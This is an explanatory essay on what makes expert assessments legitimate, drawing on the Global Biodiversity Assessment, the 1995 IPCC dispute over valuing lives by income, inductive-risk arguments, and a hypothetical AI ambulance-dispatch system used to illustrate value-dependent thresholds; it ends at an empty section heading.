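# Legitimacy in expert assessments: who takes part, how the work is done, and why outside findings are rejected

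## What is an expert assessment, and what makes it legitimate?

An expert assessment is a formal, public effort to gather and judge existing knowledge to help people make decisions. Governments rely on such assessments for climate change, fisheries, drug-resistant infections and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The questions are technical, but the answers usually also depend on value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable and whose losses count. From the 1990s onwards, a group of researchers, many of them at Harvard, compared environmental assessments to find out why decision makers act on some and ignore others. They concluded that good science was not enough, because audiences also asked whether an assessment was relevant to their own choices and whether its organizers had run it fairly. The researchers call this kind of fairness legitimacy.

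The Global Biodiversity Assessment is one of the cases in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the assessment in Jakarta in November 1995, at a meeting of the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. In its press release, UNEP (1995) described an independent, peer-reviewed work of 1,140 pages by over 1,500 scientists and experts, and called it the most comprehensive analysis of the subject ever attempted. According to the 2002 paper, the treaty's member countries, its main intended audience, largely ignored the assessment and had little interest in the questions the assessors had asked.

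*Biodiversity Since Rio* (Raustiala and Victor, 1996) shows that the member countries were interested in other issues. They were arguing about the safety of genetically modified organisms, patents on genetic material and who should share in the profits. At the same meeting where UNEP launched the Assessment, they agreed to negotiate a binding protocol on modified organisms, especially on their movement across borders. The Assessment gave modified organisms nine pages and did not mention cross-border movement.

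It is less clear that the assessors were at fault. Raustiala and Victor thought the protocol distracted from forests and other habitats, and they called the Assessment perhaps the most impressive product of the whole biodiversity effort. Cash and colleagues cite Raustiala and Victor's article to support their claim that the Assessment was "largely ignored", but the article appeared only six months after the Assessment's launch and does not describe how governments received it. Hrabanski and Pesche (2015) provide better evidence in *From the GBA to the IPBES*. They went through the archives and interviewed more than fifteen key figures from the biodiversity assessments, and they confirm that government representatives received the Assessment poorly and that it never entered the treaty's official process.

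Hrabanski and Pesche give a different explanation. Scientists, mostly from northern countries, ran the Assessment almost alone and without any political mandate, and they consulted governments only occasionally, when drafts were ready for proofreading. (Hrabanski and Pesche also count close to 300 experts, where UNEP counted over 1,500.) In one account, governments found the work irrelevant, and in the other, they felt it was not their own. Both explanations fit the facts, and a single case isn't enough to tell which is right. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2001 to 2005 doesn't help much either, because it changed both the participants and the questions. Its organisers raised $16 million, compared with their predecessors' $3.3 million, from many more donors and put policy people on the board. They also reframed the subject around what ecosystems do for human well-being.

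### What counts as an assessment

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) provides the usual definition of an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it publicly available in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can fairly easily tell who took part, who issued the result and what the result is. "Selected" leaves open which kinds of knowledge the assessors include. The decision makers may work in companies, laboratories and campaign groups as well as in governments.

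The phrase "publicly available" is meant to exclude private advice. When a chief scientist briefs a minister in private, outsiders cannot see the evidence used or contest the conclusions. Assessment is less sharply separated from original research. Clark and colleagues allow for assessors who run new studies, but assessors mostly select and organise what others have already found, as Hrabanski and Pesche stress. Assessment is also distinct from regulation. Under some fisheries treaties, standing scientific committees recommend catch quotas to the member countries, which then decide whether to adopt a quota.

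An assessment therefore has only as much influence as its readers give it, and it can change what people do only by changing what they believe. Clark and colleagues first looked for the source of that influence in the reports. Partway through the project, they decided that it almost always came from the longer process around the report: who gathered the data, who argued with whom, and who learned from whom, before and after publication.

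### Credibility, salience and perceived legitimacy

On their account, whether an audience takes up an assessment depends on three beliefs. Credibility is the audience's belief that the assessment meets scientific and technical standards. Salience is the belief that the assessment is relevant to the choices the audience faces. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the assessors worked fairly and took the audience's concerns into account.

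Cash and colleagues show where each belief comes in by building up a simple situation. With one scientist and one decision maker, the obvious danger is that the scientist answers a question the decision maker does not have, which is a failure of salience. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker has to work out whom to believe, and credibility starts to matter. In their account, legitimacy becomes a problem once an assessment has more than one audience. Two decision makers with different interests may disagree about whether the scientists were fair in choosing whose framing of the problem to adopt, whose worries to look into and which options to leave out.

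Suppose the residents of an apartment building must decide whether to repair or replace an old lift, and they commission a report.

- If the author is the chairman's nephew, who has never worked on a lift, the report lacks credibility.
- If a qualified engineer writes a careful study of the lift's electricity use, the residents can trust every figure and still not know whether to repair or replace. The report lacks salience.
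- If the engineer answers the right question and gets the costs right, but speaks only to the owners on the ground floor, the report lacks legitimacy in the eyes of the woman on the sixth floor who uses a wheelchair. Nobody asked her what three weeks without a lift would mean. She may accept all the engineering and still refuse to treat the matter as settled.

The failures are easy to confuse because the residents disregard the report in each case, but they call for different remedies. A better-qualified author would not help the woman on the sixth floor, and consulting her would not fix the nephew's report. Similarly, Cash and colleagues point out that farmers need to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. A more accurate forecast of total rainfall does not give them the timing.

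### Legitimate to whom?

All three are judgements that people make about an assessment, and they vary from one audience to another. Cash and colleagues give the United States Congress, farmers in Zimbabwe and fishers in Nova Scotia as examples of audiences with their own standards. In its early years the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had strict procedures for vetting and peer review. But participants from developing countries began to question it because they saw few scientists from their part of the world and little of their perspective in the work.

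Whether a report is legitimate in this sense depends on the audience. But people are more likely to find an assessment credible or legitimate when others already do. Few of them can check the science, so they judge by signs such as who took part and how the assessors worked.

Pleasing several audiences at once is hard because strengthening one of the three beliefs can weaken another. If politicians help set the questions, salience may rise but credibility may fall, since the science now looks exposed to politics. If they are excluded to protect the science, the assessors may end up answering questions nobody is asking. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), writes that institutions which fail to balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy lose authority and wither. There are ways around this conflict. For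 example, the organisers of the US National Assessment of climate change first assembled regional groups to help set the agenda, and only then narrowed the work to expert analysis. Sometimes there is no conflict, because local people know things that the scientists do not, and including them can make the result more credible too.

### Being thought legitimate and being legitimate

Everything so far concerns what audiences believe, and audiences can be wrong. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Disputes about the World Trade Organization are typically about its normative legitimacy, not about how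 many people approve of it.

An assessment panel makes no rules and punishes nobody, so Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy needs adapting. Its most useful part here is the idea of a content-independent reason, meaning a reason to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of that particular rule. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason. Someone reading an assessment has made no promise, so her reason is weaker, but her position is similar in that she usually cannot verify the findings herself. If the assessors picked their members openly, heard the people with something to lose and published their own disagreements, she has some reason to take the findings as a starting point, including the ones she dislikes. An assessment is normatively legitimate if the assessors' conduct deserves that kind of acceptance, whether or not anyone believes it does.

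Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy should be a less demanding standard than justice, because people who disagree deeply about justice still need institutions they can all support. Calling an institution legitimate but flawed means that critics should reform it rather than reject it outright. Buchanan and Keohane also want such institutions to be open to outside criticism, so that the institutions' goals can change.

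They also deny that the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate, since many states are undemocratic and violate the rights of their own citizens. If that argument applies to assessments, a mandate from governments would have fixed only part of what was wrong with the Global Biodiversity Assessment. It might well have changed how ministers saw the work, but it would not have shown that the assessors had been fair to people those ministers did not represent.

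### Three things "condition" can mean

Someone who calls legitimacy a condition for an expert assessment could be making any of three claims.

- Without legitimacy, people will not use the assessment. This is a claim about behaviour, and it concerns perceived legitimacy. Researchers can test it by finding out what audiences believe and then watching what they do.
- Without legitimacy, the assessment has no right to anyone's reliance. This is a claim about normative legitimacy. Opinion surveys cannot settle it, because the disagreement is over what fairness requires.
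- Without legitimacy, the assessment is likelier to be wrong. The thought is that an unfair process shuts out people who know something. Testing it means comparing what different processes concluded with what turned out to be true.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A government could secretly rig a panel, and the public might follow the panel's findings even though it had no right to be followed. A small, closed group of excellent scientists could get everything right and persuade nobody. The Global Biodiversity Assessment may come close to that, if Raustiala and Victor were good judges of its quality. Even a scrupulously fair panel can be wrong if the science of its day is wrong.

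Most of the environmental research concerns whether assessments are used, and even on that question its claims vary in strength. Clark and colleagues write that enough salience, credibility and legitimacy together appeared to be a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for influence. They add that they meant to explore propositions and leave the testing of hypotheses to others. Three years earlier, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and colleagues had claimed only that efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they raise all three at once, which allows for exceptions.

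The stricter version is also hard to refute. Cash and colleagues hold that each belief must pass a threshold, which varies from issue to issue and over time. They say their point is only that thresholds exist. Anyone can therefore explain a neglected report after the fact by saying that it missed one of the thresholds. A proper test would measure what an audience thinks of an assessment before anyone knows whether that audience will use it.

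Designers of new assessments have not waited for such a test. In its advice on an international evidence panel for antimicrobial resistance, Global Strategy Lab (2025) treats credibility, relevance and legitimacy as design requirements from the start. Under legitimacy it asks for inclusive, accountable and transparent processes. It lists a firewall against political influence under credibility, though a country that suspected its rivals of steering the panel would surely see the firewall as a matter of fairness. This is sensible design advice, but it does not separate the three claims. A panel could meet the legitimacy requirement by appearing inclusive, which might be enough to get it used but would not make it more accurate or give it a right to be relied on.

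These questions now apply to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) and the International AI Safety Report, among others. The panel is a group of 40 independent experts from all regions. The UN General Assembly established it by a resolution of August 2025, as the panel notes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The International AI Safety Report reviews the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

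## Where do values enter a technical assessment?

Value judgements enter an assessment when the assessors choose the question, choose what to measure, add up harms of different kinds, decide how much evidence is enough, and word the conclusion. A dispute at the IPCC in 1995 involved most of these judgements. The panel was finishing a report on the economics of climate change, and several governments refused to accept the summary because the economists had put a higher price on lives in rich countries than on lives in poor ones.

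### Choosing the question and the measure

The economists could have started from more than one question. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (1995) describes three frameworks for climate decisions: finding the best result for the world as a whole, focusing on the rules for making decisions, and working out how separate governments can agree to share the costs. Someone looking for the best global result can leave out who caused the warming, which was a central question for a country that had emitted little and expected to suffer a lot.

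Philosophers who want to keep values out of science usually accept that values influence the choice of question. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, describes their standard reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and so is not part of scientific method. That reply may be fair for a laboratory, but it is less useful to an assessor, whose readers have a decision to make. The nine pages on modified organisms in the Global Biodiversity Assessment reflected a judgement about what mattered, and the governments at the Jakarta meeting had judged differently.

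Values also enter, less visibly, through the choice of measure. The IPCC acknowledged that gross domestic product is an imperfect measure of well-being, largely because it leaves out damage to nature. It also warned that warming might wipe out entire cultures, and that no indicator existed for the economic value of such a loss. Leaving a loss out of an estimate because there is no indicator for it in effect values it at zero.

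The method of converting damages into dollars also matters. In a letter to other ministers dated 24 March 1995, Kamal Nath, then India's environment minister, complained that the economists had not adjusted their dollar figures for the lower prices in poor countries (purchasing power). The letter appears in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). Without the adjustment, a wrecked house in India counts for less than a similar house in Germany, even if both families have lost just as much.

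### The price of a statistical life

To compare the harm from warming with the cost of preventing it, the economists put floods, failed harvests and deaths on a single scale of money. They also had to add up harms at different times, which economists do by discounting, or counting a loss for less the further in the future it is. In the IPCC's example, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $370 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only $7.60 at 5 per cent. The IPCC called the choice of rate "a question of values", since it weighs the costs people bear now against the damage their descendants may suffer.

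To value deaths, the economists used the value of a statistical life, which a later IPCC report explains in a section on *The Use of Average Damages*. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. The figure depends on what people can afford, so it is generally lower in poor countries.

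The 1995 report valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones, according to *Global row over value of human life*, by the journalist Fred Pearce (1995). The economists, whose lead author was David Pearce of University College London, estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause damage worth 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, the results put the damage in the rich countries of the OECD at twice that in the rest of the world combined, although the OECD had a fifth of the world's population.

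The choice of values affects the total. Suppose, for example, that warming kills 100 people, 10 in a rich country and 90 in a poor one.

| Value placed on each life | Total damage | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (rich), $100,000 (poor) | $24 million | 37.5% |
| $240,000 for everyone (the average) | $24 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $150 million | 90% |

The number of deaths is the same in every row. Using the average value leaves the total unchanged but shows that most of the harm falls on the poor country. Using the rich country's value makes the total more than six times as large, so the benefits of an expensive climate policy could far exceed its cost.

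Nath called the procedures "absurd and discriminatory". He rejected the idea that the money value of a life should depend on the victim's income, and added that developing countries bore no responsibility for causing the problem. In July, just before governments met in Geneva to approve the summary, a British newspaper printed the figures. The article, *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995), quoted Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, who called the calculations "ludicrous". Michael Grubb of the Royal Institute of International Affairs objected instead to the precision of the estimate of 1.5 to 2 per cent, which he considered "ridiculously definite". He thought the true cost could be anything from almost nothing to a quarter of world output.

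In Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary. They wanted every life to have the same value, preferably the higher one. Aubrey Meyer, whose Global Commons Institute in London had organised much of the opposition, pointed out that cutting emissions would cost more than 2 per cent of world output. He said governments that accepted the estimates would conclude that letting the warming happen was cheaper.

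The economists refused to change the chapter. David Pearce called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He also made more specific replies:

- A common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC had not asked his team to use one.
- Averaging the values would make little difference to the overall conclusions.
- Valuing every life at the higher level had no scientific basis.
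- The chapter contained plenty to justify action on climate change, and he had often called for action himself.

He told Times Higher Education that the chapter only recorded that people value risks differently, partly because their incomes differ. Richard Tol, another of the economists, said that the IPCC's job was to review the literature, and that "the literature is largely silent".

Pearce was right about the average, as the table suggests. He was also right that no measurement could show every life to be worth $1.5 million, but no measurement could show that a global total should give a dollar the same weight whoever pays it. Poor people do pay less to avoid risks, but treating the sum of those payments as the harm the world should weigh against the cost of prevention is a choice. Tol's defence has a similar gap. If nearly all the published studies value lives by income, a faithful review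 will do so too, and the reviewers will have adopted the studies' value judgement without making one themselves.

Some of the criticism was purely technical. Meyer noticed that the economists priced lives on the assumption that poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work projected emissions on the assumption that those countries would grow richer. Even an economist who approved of valuing lives by income would have had to fix that inconsistency. The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* observes that people in environmental disputes often present disagreements about values as disagreements about facts. Both kinds of disagreement were present at Geneva, and the governments' complaint that the work "contained errors" covered both.

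Under IPCC rules, the summary had to match the scientists' chapter and governments had to approve it, so neither side could overrule the other. The approved summary kept the estimates but added warnings. It recorded "no consensus" on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and noted that almost all the studies had valued lives in developing countries below those in developed ones. Valuing all lives equally at the global average, the authors wrote, could leave the total unchanged but would markedly increase the developing world's share. Valuing them all at the level typical of rich countries would raise the total several times over.

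The IPCC's next report used a single value of life for everyone, citing an average of about one million euros. It said that many analysts considered it unacceptable to use different values for a policy that the whole international community had to decide. The IPCC (2007) later described this as a recommendation meant to treat all human beings as equal. The vetoing governments won the argument for equal values, but the standard became the average, which David Pearce had been willing to call legitimate, rather than the higher level they preferred.

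### How much evidence is enough?

Even if everyone agrees on the question, the measure and the weights, the assessors still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to report a finding. Rudner argued that this decision always involves a value judgement. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, he reasoned, so scientists who accept or reject one must judge how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. He would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

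Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk, a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, finds in Carl Hempel's work. Statisticians deal with this risk when they choose a significance level, which limits how often a test will report an effect when there is none. The usual level is 5 per cent, but Rudner quotes the view, from a textbook of his day, that there is "nothing sacred" about this or the other common levels.

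A simple rule makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that something is dangerous. Let *a* be the loss from a false alarm and *b* the loss from a missed danger, each compared with getting the answer right.

- If the assessors report danger, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*.
- If they report no danger, they are wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pb*.

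Reporting danger is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*. Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* < *p*(*a* + *b*), and so:

**Report danger when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).**

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is one half. The worse a missed danger is by comparison, the lower the threshold.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first. Testers simulate its first year of service 200 times and see a serious failure in 20 runs, so they put the probability of one at 0.10. The developer and the community the ambulances serve both accept this figure and agree about what a failure would do. The developer considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm, which would keep a useful system out of service. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, its threshold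 is 1/5, or 0.20. Since 0.10 is below that, the developer reports no danger. The community considers a missed danger nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 19, its threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, so it reports danger.

Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and more expertise would not bring them to agree, though more evidence might. If further tests moved the probability to 0.02 or to 0.50, the developer and the community would agree, because neither figure lies between their thresholds. Values decide the matter here only because the evidence is neither strong nor weak, as is often the case when somebody commissions an assessment.

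Inductive risk also arises well before the final verdict. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face it when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In one, summarised in the reading notes *Douglas on choices and values in science*, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and prepared slides of their livers. Over the following years, three groups examined the slides and got different results because they applied different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. Examiners make this judgment before anyone has calculated a probability. A strict standard avoids false alarms but may miss real cancers, which makes dioxin look less dangerous, while a looser standard has the opposite effect.

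### Wording the conclusion

After finishing the calculations, the assessors still have to put the result into words. "The tests did not show that the ambulance system is unsafe" and "the system has a one in ten chance of a serious failure in its first year" could both describe the same 200 simulations. A hospital manager who read only one of these sentences would probably act differently depending on which one it was.

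The IPCC faced this problem with its damage figures. Its approved summary described total damage as "a few per cent" of world output, which was vaguer than the estimate that had annoyed Grubb. It also warned readers not to treat the range of published estimates as a confidence interval, because the underlying studies used such different assumptions. For the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon, it printed published estimates of $5 to $125 without endorsing any of them, which was careful but still gave readers numbers they could use.

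Economists use the term "value of a statistical life" for what people will pay to reduce a small risk, but a minister or newspaper reader will naturally take it to mean what a person is worth. A plainer name would have prevented some of the anger but would not have answered Nath's objection. He understood that the figures varied with income, and he objected to that.

### Can experts just report the probabilities?

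A natural reply is that experts should stop giving verdicts. In the ambulance example, the testers could publish only the figure of 0.10 and let the developer and the community apply their own thresholds.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. His best argument concerns a batch of polio vaccine that tests show is fairly likely to be free of live virus. Whether that is likely enough to accept the claim depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the claim does not include that information. People will use one finding for many decisions in which errors have different consequences, so no single probability threshold for acceptance can be right for all of them. The same problem applies to the findings of an assessment with a worldwide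 audience.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.10 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.10, and so has made the same kind of value judgement about that hypothesis. But someone can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a separate claim about how confident to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist may hold whatever degree of belief she likes in private, but when she advises a government she has to express it in some public form, and her choice of form can lead to mistakes that harm people.

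The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended another version of the reply. He argues that scientists can hedge their claims, by giving ranges or by stating what follows if a certain assumption holds, until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt and there is no significant risk of error to weigh.

Such hedging is good practice, but it comes late in the process. Suppose that, besides the 20 clear failures, the ambulance testers saw 24 runs in which callers waited far too long and the records do not show whether anyone was harmed. If the testers leave these out, the probability of a serious failure is 20 in 200, or 0.10. If they count them, it is 44 in 200, or 0.22, which is above even the developer's threshold. By deciding what "serious" means, the testers settle the matter for everyone, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell that they made this choice. They could publish both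 figures, just as economists run their models with several discount rates. But a few dozen choices with two options each would give billions of combinations, so somebody has to decide which choices are important enough to show.

Sometimes experts have no probability to report. The IPCC said it could not gauge the range of uncertainty in the damage estimates from the literature. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians of his day thought it often impossible to justify any numerical probability. He discusses one rule for such cases, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to the ambulance system, this rule would lead both the developer and the community to report danger, since both consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but it still depends on values because someone has to judge how bad each outcome would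 be.

This argument stems from a disagreement about the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in how scientists weigh evidence. Defenders can grant that nobody fully achieves it and still think scientists should try, much as judges should try to be impartial. MacGillivray (2019) wants values handled openly in a structured analysis of the decision rather than mixed in informally by risk assessors. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, thinks scientists whose work guides policy should not even aim for the ideal. In her view, a scientist who could foresee that an error would poison people would be irresponsible to ignore that when deciding how sure to be.

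MacGillivray's and Douglas's positions are closer than they sound. MacGillivray worries about hidden values, and Douglas about consequences that nobody has considered. Reporting probabilities is the right way to deal with the final threshold, because it leaves that decision to the people who will live with it. But it does little about the choices that went into the probability, and assessors need some set of values to guide those choices.

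### Whose values?

One answer is that experts should use their own values and disclose them. Rudner thought scientists would become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. In 1995, the Global Commons Institute called on other analysts to make their ethical positions explicit. The National Academies' committee recommends that assessors explain in detail how they reached each conclusion, so that readers can apply their own values.

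Any assessment can easily disclose some of its value judgments, but the 1995 dispute suggests that disclosure is not enough. According to Lean, the IPCC documents openly admitted that the calculations were "controversial" and that they "reflect discrimination against the less well off". The admission did nothing to calm the governments concerned, which wanted a total that did not rest on values they rejected.

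A different answer is that assessors should set their own values aside and use the public's. The philosophers Andrew Schroeder and Kristen Intemann have argued for versions of this. Schroeder thinks that when scientists have to rely on values, they should generally use those of the public or its representatives. Intemann thinks value judgements in climate modelling are legitimate when they promote aims that have democratic support. This approach is attractive because the economists are unelected, and a citizen who dislikes the values behind a figure can at least try to change them by political means.

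The IPCC's later work on the value of life shows how assessors might take a value from public policy instead of from their own consciences. Valuing every life at the average is mathematically the same as weighting each person's dollars in inverse proportion to income, so that a dollar from someone with a tenth of the income counts ten times as much. The assessors defended this weighting partly by arguing that it broadly matched how governments already redistribute income.

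It is harder to do across borders. Governments redistribute within their own countries, but few are nearly as generous to foreigners, so the reported match does not show that any public wants to weight the whole world's incomes this way. In 1995 the governments disagreed, and some had not been elected. Even within one democracy, a majority that lives close to a hospital may care less about ambulance failures than people in outlying villages.

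The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose that experts act like mapmakers instead of choosing one set of values. The experts would work out several policy pathways, trace the consequences of each, including the unwelcome ones, and show which values would lead someone to prefer it. The public and its representatives would then choose, and might revise their goals after seeing what it would take to reach them.

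For the ambulance system, a simple map has only two regions. At a probability of 0.10, the boundary between them is where a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks the ratio is lower should go ahead, and anyone who thinks it is higher should treat the system as dangerous. If the 24 doubtful runs count as failures, the boundary falls to about three and a half. A fuller map would add other options, such as keeping a human dispatcher on duty for the first year, which might suit both sides. The testers can draw the map without deciding how bad a missed danger is, and the developer and the community can each find their own position on it.

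Mapping seems the best of the three proposals for an assessment with many audiences, at least where a few value judgements drive the result. The 1995 summary was a rough map of this kind, since readers could see which way the damage estimates would move if every life counted equally. But mapping takes a lot of work, and the experts cannot map every combination of values. Disclosure is probably the most that readers can expect for the many small choices inside the analysis. Someone must also decide which pathways to include. The governments that vetoed the draft in Geneva complained that it implicitly endorsed unequal values, and the version they later approved includes the comparison with equal ones.

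## How do people judge whether an assessment is legitimate?

People mostly judge an assessment by how it was made, because they cannot check the findings. The governments that met in Geneva in 1995 could object to the price of a life because the assessment stated it as a sum of money. Most value judgements lie deeper in the analysis, where a minister or a farmer is unlikely to find them. According to Cash and colleagues, such readers judge credibility "by proxy". They look at whether the results seemed to come from science or from vested interests, which experts took part, and whether the organisations involved have been right before. They judge legitimacy in much the same way, by who took part and who chose them, whether the process was fair to people like themselves, and how the assessors produced, checked and spread the information.

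This account comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, the Harvard research programme to which Cash and Clark belonged. By early 2001 its members had examined more than 12 assessment processes and written over 30 papers, according to Eckley's *Designing effective assessments*. At first they were mainly interested in what makes an assessment credible, and they added salience and legitimacy after a first round of case studies.

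### Who took part, and who chose them

The list of authors is the easiest thing for an outsider to check. The IPCC gained legitimacy among developing countries when it put scientists from those countries on the author teams of all its chapters. According to Eckley, this worked even though some of the new co-authors did little to shape what the chapters said. In several other cases, participation "on paper", such as attending the meeting that approved the assessment, seemed to be enough for legitimacy. But countries tended to find an assessment salient, or relevant, only if their own people had contributed substantially to it.

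A trusted sponsor can make up for a narrow group of authors. During negotiations to protect the ozone layer, governments accepted a series of assessments written mainly by American and British scientists. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP were among the sponsors, and every country in the talks could regard both as partly its own. Eckley thinks the same work would not have had this standing if it had come from the United States or Britain alone.

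If adding co-authors' names is enough to make an assessment seem legitimate, organisers can achieve this with little effort. Whether the assessment deserves acceptance depends on whether the added co-authors could have changed a chapter they disagreed with, which outsiders rarely see. Even a token place may be worth having, because a co-author who contributes nothing can still read the drafts and tell people at home about any problems in them.

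Audiences also care about how organisers choose participants. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 1999 report on the state of Europe's environment, it set up a steering committee with the European Commission, its main client, and worked less with the member states. The Commission found the report relevant, but the agency had not foreseen how this arrangement would affect the member states' response to it. The Commission, the member states and industry took part in the European Union's chemical risk assessments at that time, but environmental groups, academics and the public did not. Someone who distrusted chemical companies could object to this choice of participants before reading the findings on toxicity.

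Adding participants does not always make an assessment seem more legitimate. Cash and colleagues point out that another audience may consider a new participant illegitimate. An environmental group might welcome a seat for itself but object to one for a pesticide manufacturer, and the manufacturer might welcome its own seat but object to the group's.

### Whether the process heard their concerns

In the years before the northern cod collapsed off Newfoundland and Labrador, inshore fishermen, who worked close to the coast, judged the scientific assessment of the stock unfair because it left out their observations. The scientists estimated the stock partly from how much offshore boats caught for a given amount of fishing. The inshore fishermen saw their own catches falling, but the scientists had no comparable way of including those observations. The fishermen also distrusted the advisory committee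 because it sat inside Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans, which they considered politicised. The department later made the process more transparent and opened it to more groups, and Cash and colleagues report that early interviews suggested a gain in both legitimacy and credibility.

Being heard seems to matter most at the beginning of an assessment. Eckley suggests that people who take part at the very start, when the organisers are deciding what to ask, are more likely to consider the process fair. Someone who joins later can correct an answer but usually cannot change the question. The inshore fishermen could have told the scientists at the outset that offshore catches were only part of the evidence.

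People may therefore accept a finding they dislike if the assessors took their concerns seriously. Clark and colleagues write that even people who are looking for information distrust other people's claims unless the process reassures them "that their legitimate interests will be respected". A fisherman, for example, might accept a cut in his quota only if the scientists had used his logbooks. The cod dispute does not test this, because the inshore fishermen never received bad news from a process they considered fair. Psychologists have tested the idea more directly, in experiments on the effects of having a say.

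### How the assessors handled the information

Scientists usually rely on peer review to show that they have checked their work, but it reassures some audiences more than others. Cash and colleagues imagine a state geological survey that assesses an underground water supply. State officials trust the result because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other experts have reviewed the work. Local landowners reply that the geologists do not understand conditions on their land. More peer review would not persuade the landowners, but measurements from their own wells might.

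How an assessment reaches people also affects what they think of it. Farmers cannot use a forecast that arrives after planting, and many people find it hard to act on a probability. Some assessors respond by letting users investigate their own questions. For the treaty on air pollution that crosses borders in Europe and North America, a research institute in Austria built a computer model of acid rain that let users explore the results.

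Reporting disagreement is harder to get right, because it makes an assessment fairer but also easier to attack. An assessment that hides its authors' disagreements is unfair to the minority and to readers who would have agreed with them. But as Cash and colleagues note, people who oppose an assessment's implications will cite any uncertainty or dispute in it as a reason not to believe it.

Opponents can use the other two cues in the same way. A government that dislikes a conclusion can nearly always find a region with too few authors or a group the organisers failed to consult. The complaint may be sincere and even correct, but the government might have rejected the conclusion even if the process had been perfect. So when an audience says it rejected an assessment because the process was unfair, that alone does not show that a fairer process would have changed its mind.

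### The threshold claim

Cash and colleagues hold that an assessment's credibility, salience and legitimacy each have to pass a threshold. Suppose each is scored out of ten, and an audience ignores any assessment that scores below 4 on any of them.

| | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy | Total | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 | 2 | Fails |
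| Assessment B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | Passes |

Assessment A has the higher total, and the audience ignores it all the same. In symbols, if *C*, *S* and *L* are the three scores, an assessment passes when the smallest of them is at least 4:

**min(*C*, *S*, *L*) ≥ 4.**

Even so, the audience may do nothing about B, perhaps because it has no money or because an election is coming.

If the threshold claim is right, organisers who worry about A's reception should try to make it more legitimate. Raising its legitimacy from 2 to 4 would be enough, even if A lost some credibility because opening up the process made it look more political. Scientists will be inclined to add another round of peer review instead, but that would achieve nothing, even though it might raise A's credibility from 9 to 10.

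Each audience gives its own scores, so A might get 9, 8 and 7 from the ministries that commissioned it and 9, 8 and 2 from the fishing villages it affects. The minimum can also differ. In the long-running talks on European air pollution, negotiators found government scientists credible enough, but Eckley doubts that the same arrangement would have been credible on climate change, where the disputes were fiercer. If the minimum for credibility is 4 in the air pollution talks and 7 in the climate talks, B passes only in the first.

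A simpler possibility is that the three qualities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. A should then do better than B. To tell the two views apart, researchers need lopsided assessments like A, because both views predict that an assessment that is strong on everything will do better than one that is weak on everything.

### Nebraska and Texas

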